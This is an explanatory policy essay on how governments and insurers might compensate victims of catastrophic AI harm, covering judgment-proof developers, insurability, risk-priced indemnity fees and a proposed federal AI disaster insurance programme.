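# Government-run and insurer-run compensation for catastrophic AI harm

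## Why developers may not pay for a catastrophe

AI harm is catastrophic when the damage could exceed what the system's developer, or the developer's insurers, can pay. Researchers' examples include an AI-assisted biological attack, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and a system that escapes human control. No such event has happened yet, but how a country plans to pay for one affects how much care developers take now.

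Ordinary liability works badly when a company causes more harm than it can pay for. There are two main proposals for dealing with this problem. Under a public programme, the government charges frontier developers (the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) according to the risk each creates, and takes on their liability for defined catastrophes. Under the main alternative, developers buy cover from private insurers, who set premiums according to the risk and require precautions.

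### Liability and its limit

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent harm, because they expect to have to pay for it. Both effects depend on the company having the money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used the term "judgment proof" for individuals and firms that cannot pay in full what a court orders them to pay. Logue points out in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* that such a party will never bear the full cost of its accidents, whatever rule the courts use to decide who is liable.

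Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than the $50 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $500 million a year. A safety measure that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year but save the developer only $250 million. If the measure cost $1 billion a year, it would be well worth buying for society, but a developer that considered only its own finances would decline.

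If the possible damage in the example grew to $5 trillion, the developer's expected loss would stay at $500 million. Gabriel Weil, a law scholar at the University of Houston, concludes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that past a certain size of harm, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

Even a large frontier developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). But much of such a company's value lies in the profits that investors expect later, and a catastrophe caused by its own model would probably wipe out those expectations just when it had to compensate the victims. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that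 the developers that pull ahead are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risks. If so, even a developer that could pay might take too little care, because it would not expect to have to pay.

### Who promises to pay whom

Insurance is the usual answer to both problems. A liability insurer promises to pay what the policyholder owes to others, up to a policy limit, in return for a premium. If the premium is risk-priced, meaning that it rises and falls with the expected harm, the developer pays a definite cost for the risk every year instead of facing a remote cost that it may never pay in full.

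Governments and other insurers can stand behind a developer too, and the arrangements differ in who contracts with whom.

| Arrangement | Who promises to pay | Who receives the promise | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | A private insurer | The developer | A premium |
| Reinsurance | A reinsurer, private or public | The insurer | Nothing directly; the insurer may pass on the cost in its premium |
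| Indemnification | The government | The developer | An indemnity fee, if the government charges one |
| Government backstop | The government, for losses above a set level | Private insurers or an industry pool | Nothing directly; any charge first reaches the insurers or the pool |

The last column matters most for prevention. A government that indemnifies a developer can set the developer's charge itself, but one that reinsures or backstops insurers can only influence what they charge.

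All four arrangements carry the risk of moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that requiring companies to insure tends to improve their incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful they are, and weakens those incentives when insurers cannot. This is because an insurer can charge careful companies lower premiums only if it can tell which companies are careful.

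### What makes a risk hard to insure

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether private insurance can handle a risk, published in 1982 by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re. Five of its nine criteria are actuarial: whether losses occur at random, how large the biggest possible loss is, how large the average loss is, how often losses occur, and how much more the policyholder knows than the insurer. Two concern the market, which are whether insurers can charge adequate premiums and offer acceptable limits. The last two are whether public policy and the law allow the cover.

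In October 2025 the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the checklist to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It judged that the technology violates three criteria under traditional insurance models: maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry. Five more criteria got an intermediate rating and only one got a clean rating, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

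The maximum loss is a problem for insurers when losses are correlated. An insurer might have 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. It can charge each policyholder somewhat more than $10,000 a year and be confident of covering the claims. If all 10,000 instead depend on a single AI model that has a 1 percent chance per year of failing everywhere at once, the average annual loss is still $100 million. But the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails. It would need about a century of premiums to cover that loss, and the model could fail before the insurer has collected them, even as early as the third year.

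The assumption of a shared model is plausible. Three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments of foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies build products on), according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Reinsurance would help insurers much less here than if their losses were independent, because the reinsurer would face claims from all of them at once.

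The lack of a loss record makes pricing even harder. Warehouse insurers have decades of claims to show what a fire costs. For AI, CSIS lists losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This range somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the list mixes a customer-service error, a fraud that used a faked video and a copyright dispute, which an insurer would normally price separately. But past claims also become outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so a pricing model fitted to last year's claims describes systems that customers have already replaced.

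Insurers face information asymmetry when covering AI. In a 2025 survey, underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, acknowledged that they often do not know whether a client uses AI at all. Insurers could send inspectors to each of the few frontier developers, but a developer knows far more than any outsider about a model it has not yet released.

The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and it mainly considered businesses that use generative AI and their losses from invented facts, biased outputs and copyright infringement. It expects enough claims for these losses in the medium term to estimate how often they occur. There will be no such record for catastrophes unless many of them happen. The ratings therefore probably understate how poorly catastrophic AI harm fits private insurance, at least on the actuarial criteria.

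### The market in late 2026

Insurers carry most of their current AI risk by accident. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* puts more than 90 percent of it in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI and whose premiums don't account for it.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners, who regulate insurance in the United States, had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to do so, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Some of the wording is very broad. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation that AI was used could be enough to void the cover. Approval does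 not mean an insurer has applied the exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained the right to exclude generative AI but has stated that it has no current plans to do so.

A smaller specialist market is moving the other way, selling policies that explicitly cover AI. These policies pay at most about $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 classes of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and found a mix of express cover, silent cover and active exclusion.

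Frontier developers can buy more cover than that, but still little compared with the damage a catastrophe could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged it, said that the industry did not yet have enough capacity (the capital insurers will commit to a risk) for companies of this kind. Trout and colleagues use $100 billion of direct damage as their example of an AI catastrophe, and OpenAI's reported cover would pay at most 0.3 percent of that.

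Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked at setting up a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but it adds little to what victims could collect, because its money comes from the parent. Developers also limit their liability to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The cap binds only the customer who agreed to it, so it would not stop a stranger from suing after a catastrophe. It does, however, push ordinary losses onto businesses whose own insurers are now filing exclusions.

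In the filing for its first public sale of shares, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves against later shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings alone are weak evidence. But they are consistent with what brokers report. Anthropic's insurance also did not fully pay for a far smaller loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case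 AI disaster could be too big*.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They observe that policies that don't mention AI already cover much of this liability. Insurance written specifically for AI, they add, is starting as cyber insurance did, and cyber insurance has since become a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts and lawmakers to address AI liability one category at a time, so that doubts about defamation, for example, do not affect the treatment of bodily injury.

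This reply is persuasive for everyday AI losses, and the exclusions may eventually lead to separate AI policies. That could be slow, since CSIS estimates that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature. The reply hardly applies to catastrophes, because the $16.6 billion figure is for a whole national market with thousands of separate policies and is little guide to what insurers would risk on a single event. Trout and colleagues are optimistic about the ordinary market and think explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers coordinate. Their lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has an interest in that market growing. Yet even they look beyond conventional insurance for the extreme cases, to a mutual (an insurer owned by the companies it insures), catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

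### The government as insurer without a policy

If a catastrophe caused more damage than the developer and its insurers could pay for, the victims or the state would bear the rest of the loss. The state would probably bear a large part of it, even if it had never agreed to. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing relief to the victims of a major disaster, or to refusing to rescue a critical part of the economy.

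Before a disaster, a government wants companies to believe that it will never step in to help, because that belief encourages them to take care and to insure. Once the disaster has happened, refusing help can no longer prevent it, and the government faces a population in need and perhaps an economy in trouble. Few elected governments would still refuse. Companies, insurers and voters can all predict this, so they have little reason to believe the government's threat to withhold help.

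The argument has fair historical support. The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 after private insurers made clear that they would not cover commercial nuclear power at a price utilities could pay. The British government helped create Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurance pool, in 1993, after bombings in London had led reinsurers to leave that market. Congress set up a federal backstop for terrorism losses in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. In these cases governments acted to keep insurance available, which is not quite the same as paying uninsured victims, but the cases do show how quickly a state comes under pressure once private cover disappears. Losing that cover can also cause economic losses far greater than the original damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion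 dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

Relief goes to victims and does not by itself cancel the developer's debts. A developer that expects to be bankrupt after a catastrophe will be indifferent to relief. Rescue keeps the company in business and may leave its shareholders with something, so the prospect of rescue weakens the incentive to take care still further. In effect, the state already insures part of the risk without charging developers a premium. The proposed programme of risk-priced fees would fill this gap.

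### Harms after which no one could be paid

A loss of $500 billion would ruin most companies and overwhelm their insurers, but a rich country could borrow the money and compensate people over many years. Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate and, as the financial columnist Matt Levine noted in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (2025), nobody to hold liable: "If AI wipes out humanity, there will be no humans left to sue." Survivors of a disaster might also go uncompensated if it left them without working courts. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives both bankruptcy and the collapse of the legal system as reasons why a court's award might never be enforceable.

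A government has a financial motive to collect fees in advance for payable catastrophes, because it will probably end up paying for them. Trout concedes that this motive disappears for existential risks, because there the government is judgment-proof too. No fund would be of use after such a catastrophe, so any charge has to discourage dangerous development beforehand by making it more expensive than safe development.

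Weil would have courts apply that pressure through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. If an AI system caused limited harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the company responsible would pay extra for having risked the catastrophe. Trout doubts that courts could estimate such near misses consistently and would rather have developers pay a fee before they train a model.

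## How a charge for risk changes a developer's choices

Once the possible damage exceeds a developer's assets, liability no longer gives the developer enough incentive to take precautions, so a fee has to. In 2024 Trout argued that the government should indemnify developers rather than reinsure their insurers, because this "removes the intermediary" and lets the government act directly on the companies that create the risk. The economics of accidents supports him only if each developer's fee depends on its own precautions. It also offers some reasons to keep an insurer between the government and the developer.

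### The developer's costs and society's costs

Shavell modelled the problem in 1986 with a handful of quantities. Suppose a developer spends c a year on care, meaning precautions such as testing and security. The yearly probability of a disaster is p(c), which falls as c rises, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the last. A disaster causes a loss L, and the developer's assets, A, are smaller than L. Society bears both the cost of the precautions and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

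c + p(c)L.

The developer can't lose more than it has, so it minimises

c + p(c)A.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause L dollars of harm, but the developer would lose only A dollars. The developer stops spending on care when another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by only a dollar. That dollar would still prevent L/A dollars of expected harm to everyone. If L is ten times A, the developer will turn down precautions that prevent almost ten dollars of expected harm for every dollar they cost.

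Suppose that a disaster would cause $1 trillion in losses, of which the developer could lose at most $100 billion, and that a safety measure costing $300 million a year would cut the yearly probability of disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. The measure would save society an expected $1 billion a year (0.1 percent of $1 trillion). It would save the developer only $100 million a year (0.1 percent of $100 billion), so the developer doesn't take it. The developer would need to have more than $300 billion of its own at stake for the measure to save it money.

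This assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes the care the law requires is not liable. If the courts required this measure, taking it would save the developer its entire expected liability of $200 million a year instead of half of it, but that is still less than the measure's $300 million cost. A required measure with the same effect that cost $150 million would save the developer money under negligence but not under strict liability.

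Precautions also cost a company near bankruptcy slightly less than their price, since the money would otherwise have gone to victims if harm occurred. Shavell noted in 2005 that this could in theory lead a poor company to take too much care, but that the effect shrinks as harm becomes less likely. In the example it is worth 0.1 percent of $300 million, or $300,000 a year, which is too little to change the result.

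Limited assets also distort activity, meaning how much risky development takes place. Without the measure, the developer's work causes $2 billion of expected harm a year, but its expected liability is only $200 million, so it will go ahead with any project that earns it more than that. If nobody else gained from the project, it would have to earn at least $1.3 billion a year to be worthwhile for society, which is the cost of the measure plus the $1 billion of expected harm that remains. AI products also benefit their users, so the right threshold for a real project may be lower. A charge can correct the level of activity and still leave care too low, or even reduce it further.

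### A fee that moves with care

Suppose the government takes over the developer's liability and charges a yearly fee of p(c)L, where c is the developer's yearly spending on safety, p(c) is the yearly probability of a catastrophe given that spending, and L is the loss it would cause. The developer then minimises c + p(c)L, which is also the total cost to society. If a $300 million safety measure cuts the fee from $2 billion a year to $1 billion, the developer will pay for it. It will also abandon projects that aren't worth the fee.

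The fee has to provide the developer's entire financial incentive to take care, because the indemnity has removed its fear of losing its $100 billion. If the fee is $2 billion whatever the developer does, a safety measure saves it nothing. Likewise, Shavell proved in 1986 that a company will take no care at all if it must buy full cover from insurers who cannot observe its care. His example was an electric utility with $200 million of assets that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Without insurance, the utility might pay for more frequent inspections and better training to protect its assets, but with insurance it might not if neither would lower its premium.

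Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, reached the same conclusion about taxes. If a tax depends only on how much a company does of an activity, the company takes no precautions, though it chooses the right amount of activity given the danger that results. He wrote that a tax might leave out precautions because they may be hard to verify or because the company may choose them after the tax is set. Both reasons would apply to AI. An official can measure the computing power used in training more easily than judge how well a company guards its models, and the company makes many decisions about monitoring a model's users long after training it.

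Real fees would probably reflect only part of the developer's care. Let s be the share of a fall in risk that the fee reflects. The measure then saves the developer s times $1 billion.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving from the measure | Does the developer pay $300 million for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $100 million | No |
| Indemnity with a fixed fee (s = 0) | Nothing | No |
| Indemnity, s = 0.1 | $100 million | No |
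| Indemnity, s = 0.2 | $200 million | No |
| Indemnity, s = 0.5 | $500 million | Yes |
| Indemnity, s = 1 | $1 billion | Yes |

The developer takes the measure only if s exceeds 0.3. If s is below 0.1, the fee gives the developer less reason to be careful than the threat of losing its assets did, so having no programme would encourage more care. The 0.1 threshold is A/L and applies to every measure that lowers the probability of the disaster, while the 0.3 threshold depends on what this particular measure costs and achieves.

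This makes indemnification most dangerous when it covers the richest developers. A company with $500 billion at stake would take the measure without any programme, because it would save $500 million a year in expected liability. If the government indemnified the company and charged a fee with s at 0.2, the saving would fall to $200 million and the company would drop the measure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the net assets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. A crude fee would do less damage at a start-up with few assets, because it already has little reason to fear liability.

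Even a fixed fee has some value, because at $2 billion a year it would stop projects worth less than that, but it would also make the remaining ones more dangerous. Which effect matters more depends on the technology. In his 2005 paper, Shavell compared compulsory insurance with a rule that companies must own a minimum amount of assets, and found that neither is always better when insurers cannot observe care. Insurance does well when precautions make little difference to the probability of harm, because reduced care then matters little. When precautions matter a lot, an asset rule does well because the companies that meet it still have their own money at stake. But a rule demanding more than $300 billion would bar the developer in the example from working, even on a project worth far more than the harm it was likely to cause.

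A fee can also influence a developer that underestimates its own risk, which liability does poorly. If the developer believes the probabilities are a tenth of those in the example, it will think the measure saves it only $10 million a year in expected liability. The fee doesn't depend on what the developer believes, so with s at 0.5 the measure still lowers it by $500 million.

### What an insurer in the middle can lose

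A developer with private insurance remains liable for whatever its policy doesn't pay. According to Trout's 2025 article, the largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to have limits in the low billions of dollars. Suppose the developer's policy has a $2 billion limit. After the disaster, the insurer pays $2 billion, the victims are still owed $998 billion, and the developer loses everything, just as it would have without the policy. The measure still saves the developer $100 million a year in expected liability. It also cuts the insurer's expected claims from $4 million a year to $2 million. Even if the insurer noticed this and lowered the premium by the full $2 million, the developer's saving would rise only to $102 million a year.

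Shavell showed in 2005 that when insurers can observe how careful a company is, a company that has to insure chooses its precautions as if the harm equaled its assets plus its cover. For the $300 million measure to be worthwhile, this developer's assets and cover together would have to exceed $300 billion, so it would need more than $200 billion of cover. Trout thinks the most a company can assemble from several large policies is about $20 billion, which would raise the developer's saving from the measure to $120 million. He estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, which is capital beyond what they expect to owe.

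The developer wouldn't choose to buy that much cover anyway. A fair premium for the full $1 trillion would be $2 billion a year, while its own expected loss without insurance is $200 million a year. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm that the developer would never have had to pay for. Shavell concluded in 1986 that a company in this position that cares only about its average costs will buy no liability insurance. This is why proposals to regulate AI through insurance usually make the insurance compulsory.

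Small policies at least do little harm to incentives in a disaster of this size. The usual moral hazard doesn't arise, because this developer loses everything with or without the policy. The remaining effect is what Shavell calls premium-related moral hazard. The developer has already spent money on the premium, so it has slightly less left to protect. With a premium of $4 million, this weakens its incentive to take the measure by $4,000 a year. A $2 billion policy therefore barely changes the developer's incentives in either direction. Under indemnification, the developer pays a fee instead of risking $100 billion, so a public programme could do far more good or far more harm than the policy.

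Premiums also include loadings, which are charges on top of expected claims for the insurer's expenses, capital, profit and uncertainty. Trout expects that any insurers who agreed to cover AI catastrophes might charge more than 10 percent of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber policies. On the $2 billion policy, 10 percent would be $200 million a year, of which $4 million would be expected claims. If the loading stayed the same after the developer adopted the measure, the premium would fall by 1 percent. If the insurer halved the whole premium because the risk had halved, the developer would save $100 million on its premium and $200 million in total. A high premium therefore gives the developer a strong incentive to be careful only if being careful would reduce the premium substantially.

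Competition can weaken the incentive further. Insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little in order to win customers and gather data on losses. An insurer that invests in making its customers safer may also lose them to a rival that can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement. In the example, the insurer would save $2 million a year in expected claims if the developer took the measure. For that saving, the insurer would be unlikely to risk losing a large customer by demanding that the developer spend $300 million.

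Insurers pay for their customers' liability, which can differ from the harm those customers cause. Trout points out that an insurer can reduce its claims by helping a customer avoid blame, and cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers whose work kept damaging information out of view. He thinks strict and clear liability would reduce this problem because legal manoeuvres would achieve less. A government fee based on expected harm would avoid the problem in principle, although developers could still try to hide risks from whoever set the fee.

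Under government reinsurance, the government's charge for risk reaches the developer only through an insurer, which can weaken the incentive. Suppose an insurer covers the full $1 trillion because the government reinsures nearly all of it. The government's charge to the insurer reflects half of any fall in risk, and the insurer passes half of that on to the developer. The measure then lowers the developer's premium by $250 million, which isn't enough to persuade the developer to take it. If the government removed the intermediary and charged the developer directly with the same accuracy, the fee would fall by $500 million and the developer would take the measure.

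Cheap reinsurance is worse still. If the government covered everything above the first $100 million at a flat price, the measure would save the insurer only $100,000 a year in expected claims. The insurer would have little financial reason to inspect the developer, let alone to charge a careful developer less.

### What an insurer in the middle can add

The arithmetic assumes that the government can judge a developer's care as well as an insurer can. But in his 2005 model, Shavell assumed that the government cannot observe care even when insurers can, because it might have less expertise in monitoring. If the government replaced the insurers in that model, nobody could charge careful companies less. A direct fee therefore works only if the government has another source of information about each developer's risk. Trout proposed surveying experts, including developers, partly because he thought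 an agency would struggle to learn what well-resourced companies know.

An insurer that inspects its customers might detect more of a fall in risk than the government does. If the government's fee reflected only 20 percent of the fall but an insurer's inspectors could detect 80 percent, the developer would respond better to the insurer, provided the insurer covered enough of the loss. That condition is much harder to meet for a $1 trillion disaster than for a $2 billion accident, where the insurer in the example would pay the whole claim and would have good reason to inspect closely.

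An insurer's conditions for coverage can affect a developer's choices more than the premium does. Suppose the law requires a developer to have insurance, and every available insurer refuses to cover it unless it adopts a safety measure that costs $300 million. The developer then compares that cost with the value of staying in business, which could be many billions, rather than with a small discount on its premium. So a policy with a low limit can still lead to a large investment in safety, but only if the developer can't find another insurer that requires less.

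Insurers may insist on such a measure even though it saves them only $2 million a year on average. A single $2 billion claim could ruin an insurer, and regulators restrict insurers whose capital falls too low, so an insurer's managers have reason to worry about more than the average loss. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million receive disproportionate attention. Public officials who misjudge the fee don't risk their agency's survival in the same way, since taxpayers would bear the loss.

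Trout expects a single specialised insurer, preferably the developers' own mutual, to work best. It would have no rivals to undercut it, and a mutual's members would have reason to watch one another because they would pay for one another's accidents. The insurer could also fund safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because competitors would benefit too. For the largest developers, he considers such problems more important than limited ability to pay. Private cover of $20 billion adds little to what a company with hundreds of billions in assets stands to lose, but an outside party focused on catastrophes might still counteract overconfidence and the race for market share.

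This argument justifies using an insurer for reasons that the model of care and assets leaves out, but it depends on the insurer demanding precautions. A captive insurer, owned by the developer, would share the developer's incentives, so Trout would not let one satisfy the insurance requirement. He has since joined an AI underwriter and moved some way from his 2024 position, but he still regards a government charge as an option for disasters beyond what insurers can cover. The two ideas are compatible because an insurer can demand precautions in return for cover up to its limit, while the government charges for the harm above it.

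### A tax that deters without a payout

A Pigouvian tax is a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. It is named after A. C. Pigou, who analysed such taxes in the early twentieth century, and the standard example is a charge on each tonne of pollution. A fee of p(c)L applies the same idea to risk by charging the developer each year for the harm it can expect to cause.

The developer compares the $300 million cost of the measure with a fee reduction of up to $1 billion. That comparison is the same whether the government saves the fee for victims or spends it on something else. An insurance premium buys a promise to pay, which would be worthless after human extinction, but a tax doesn't need such a promise to deter risk-taking.

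A company can also often afford a tax on expected harm when it could never pay for the harm itself, as Shavell noted in 2010. The developer in the example can find $2 billion a year but not $1 trillion. But at a yearly probability of 0.2 percent, the fee would exceed the developer's entire $100 billion if the loss were above $50 trillion, and most people would presumably put the loss from extinction far higher. If the government valued it at $1 quadrillion, a developer would owe $1 billion a year at a probability of one in a million, which it could pay, and $100 billion a year at one in ten thousand, which would force it to stop. For the most extreme harms, the fee therefore acts much like a ban on development above a certain risk, and an error in estimating a tiny probability could decide whether a company survives.

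The government also has to decide what happens to ordinary liability. If a developer paid the full fee and stayed liable up to the value of its assets, the measure would save it $1.1 billion a year. That is more than the harm the measure prevents, so the developer would have reason to spend too much on care. Indemnification solves this by removing the liability. The government could instead keep the liability and charge only for the part of the loss that the developer couldn't pay, which is p(c)(L − A).

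Shavell's 2010 paper supports the second approach. He found that when a government uses both tools, it should hold companies liable for all the harm they cause and use the tax only for harm that liability doesn't cover. In his model, this gap exists because victims don't always sue. He left out bankruptcy for simplicity, but the reasoning carries over to it fairly well. In the example, the smaller fee would be $1.8 billion a year without the measure and $900 million with it. The measure would save the developer $100 million in liability plus s times $900 million in fees, so the developer would take it if s were above about 0.22, instead of 0.3. Even with a fixed fee, its incentive would be almost as strong as with no programme, because its own $100 billion would still be at stake.

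Leaving the developer liable for the first $100 billion looks safer, on incentives alone, than full indemnification whenever the government can't estimate risk well. But Trout also argues that indemnification, compared with Weil's punitive damages, would reduce litigation and turn large, uncertain costs after a disaster into predictable ones beforehand. Those benefits would shrink if the developer kept that liability.

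A fee has two advantages over ordering developers to adopt the measure, even if the government knows enough to price it. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a company that obeys safety rules pays nothing for the risk that remains. After adopting the measure, the developer would still cause $1 billion of expected harm a year. A fee makes it pay for that harm, which discourages projects that aren't worth the remaining danger. The developer can also look for cheaper precautions than the one an official had in mind, as long as adopting them lowers the fee.

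The main weakness of a tax compared with liability is that the government has to estimate each company's expected harm in advance, while a court only has to measure harm that has occurred. Suppose the government can't tell which of two developers has adopted the safety measure, so it charges both the average of $1.5 billion a year. The careful developer would pay $500 million too much, the careless one would pay $500 million too little, and neither could lower its tax by changing its behaviour.

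In a companion article, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, Shavell suggests that this difficulty helps to explain why governments use such taxes mainly for pollution and rely on liability for most other harms. A tonne of a given pollutant may do similar damage whoever emits it, and victims often can't prove where it came from. The danger from an oil tanker varies much more with its hull, crew and route, so he thinks liability usually works better there. Like the danger from a tanker, catastrophic AI risk depends heavily on precautions. But liability can't make developers pay for most of the loss, so the government would have to use a tax for the kind of risk to which taxes are least suited.

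## The proposed federal programme for AI developers

In 2024 Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed a US federal programme called the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Frontier developers would pay the government an indemnity fee before each large training run, when they could still decide not to create the risk.

### How the programme would work

The programme would be compulsory for any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of effective compute. Compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, and effective compute adjusts this number for better algorithms. If a new method lets a developer train an equally capable model with half the calculations, the effective compute stays the same.

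A government agency would decide which disaster scenarios to cover and put a dollar value on each. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the scenarios' probabilities in a survey. The fee for a run would be calculated by multiplying each scenario's value by its probability and adding up the results.

The agency's decision on whether to cover human extinction could matter more than any other it made. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, according to the host of the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). At that value, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that a training run led to one would add $100 million to the fee. Human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, even without counting people who might have been born later. A one-in-a-billion chance of it would add $80 million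 to the fee, and a one-in-a-million chance would add $80 billion.

The fee schedule would stay fixed until the next survey, so a developer could work out the fee for a run before committing to it. But a developer that made its training much safer a month after a survey would have to wait for the next one before its fee could fall. If researchers discovered a new danger in the meantime, fees would not reflect it until then either.

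The programme would also have a sunset clause, which would end it on a set date unless Congress renewed it. This would force Congress to check whether the estimates still made sense and whether private insurers had become willing to take on more of the risk. But people might still be using a model years after its developer paid the fee, so the government's promise to cover that model would have to outlast the programme.

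Trout chose indemnification over reinsurance so that the government could charge developers directly, but his later project description for MATS, a research training programme, lists insuring developers and reinsuring their insurers as options to compare. He calls risk-pricing the critical challenge and warns that a badly designed federal backstop "will simply be a subsidy for AI companies".

### Where private insurance would stop

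In a companion paper the same year, Trout also proposed compulsory private insurance for catastrophes that private insurers can pay for, and reserved government schemes for those they can't. Under this proposal, developers would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be strict and capped, and nobody else would be liable.

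It isn't clear where the insurable part ends. The companion paper proposes a cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, and mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which raising the cap would probably achieve little. But Gabriel Weil's understanding in 2024 was that the largest insurance policies stopped at around $10 billion, and the federal backstop in Trout's project description starts at about the same figure. If Congress set the cap at $200 billion and the programme covered only larger losses, developers would need up to $190 billion of cover that nobody sells. The government would have to either lower the cap or help provide the cover.

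Weil suggested on AXRP a more flexible boundary for his own proposal. The law would start by assuming a low limit of insurance, which a developer could raise by buying a larger policy. If a developer bought $100 billion of cover, ordinary damages would apply to harm up to that amount. The same rule would suit an indemnity fee, which could be charged only for losses above the developer's policy. Developers would then have a reason to buy as much private cover as they could find, since each extra billion dollars would reduce their fee.

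### What a fee on computing power rewards

Trout criticises the indemnity fees that American nuclear operators pay because they depend only on a reactor's power, so operators pay the same for well-run and badly run reactors of the same size. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, which would have the same fault if every developer paid the same rate. A developer could lower its fee by making its training run smaller, but not by making a run of the same size safer.

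A common rate could still reward care a little if the survey detected improvements in the industry as a whole. Suppose five identical developers each cause $2 billion of expected harm a year, so each pays $2 billion. One of them considers a safety measure that costs $300 million a year and would halve its own expected harm. If it adopts the measure, the industry's expected harm falls from $10 billion to $9 billion, and each developer's fee falls to $1.8 billion. The developer therefore spends $300 million to save $200 million in fees, while its four rivals save a total of $800 million without spending anything on safety.

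With only three developers, the same measure would save its buyer about $333 million, more than its $300 million cost. If all five adopted it together, each would spend $300 million and save $1 billion. A common rate therefore gives developers a reason to agree on safety standards, but a single developer in a large group has little reason to go first. If the rate didn't change with precautions, perhaps because Congress had written it into law, developers would lose even this incentive, and the fee would affect only how much training they did.

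That effect could still be valuable. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even premiums based only on factors such as company size and scale of deployment would help slow the industry's race. This is plausible if competition leads developers to build and release more than is good for society. But Trout is much harsher about public compensation funds financed by a fixed tax per barrel of oil, which he says have "zero regulatory effect" and make sense only alongside strict regulation. "Zero" is too strong, since a tax on each barrel should discourage some production, but a fixed charge on compute, like the oil tax, would not encourage care.

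The fee could even discourage some precautions. If a developer used 10% more compute to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, a $2 billion fee would rise by $200 million. The agency could exempt safety training, but then officials would have to decide what counted as safety training.

Weil similarly objects to taxing AI models by size, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He told AXRP that "particularly we want to tax misalignment", meaning the tendency of an AI system to pursue goals its makers didn't intend.

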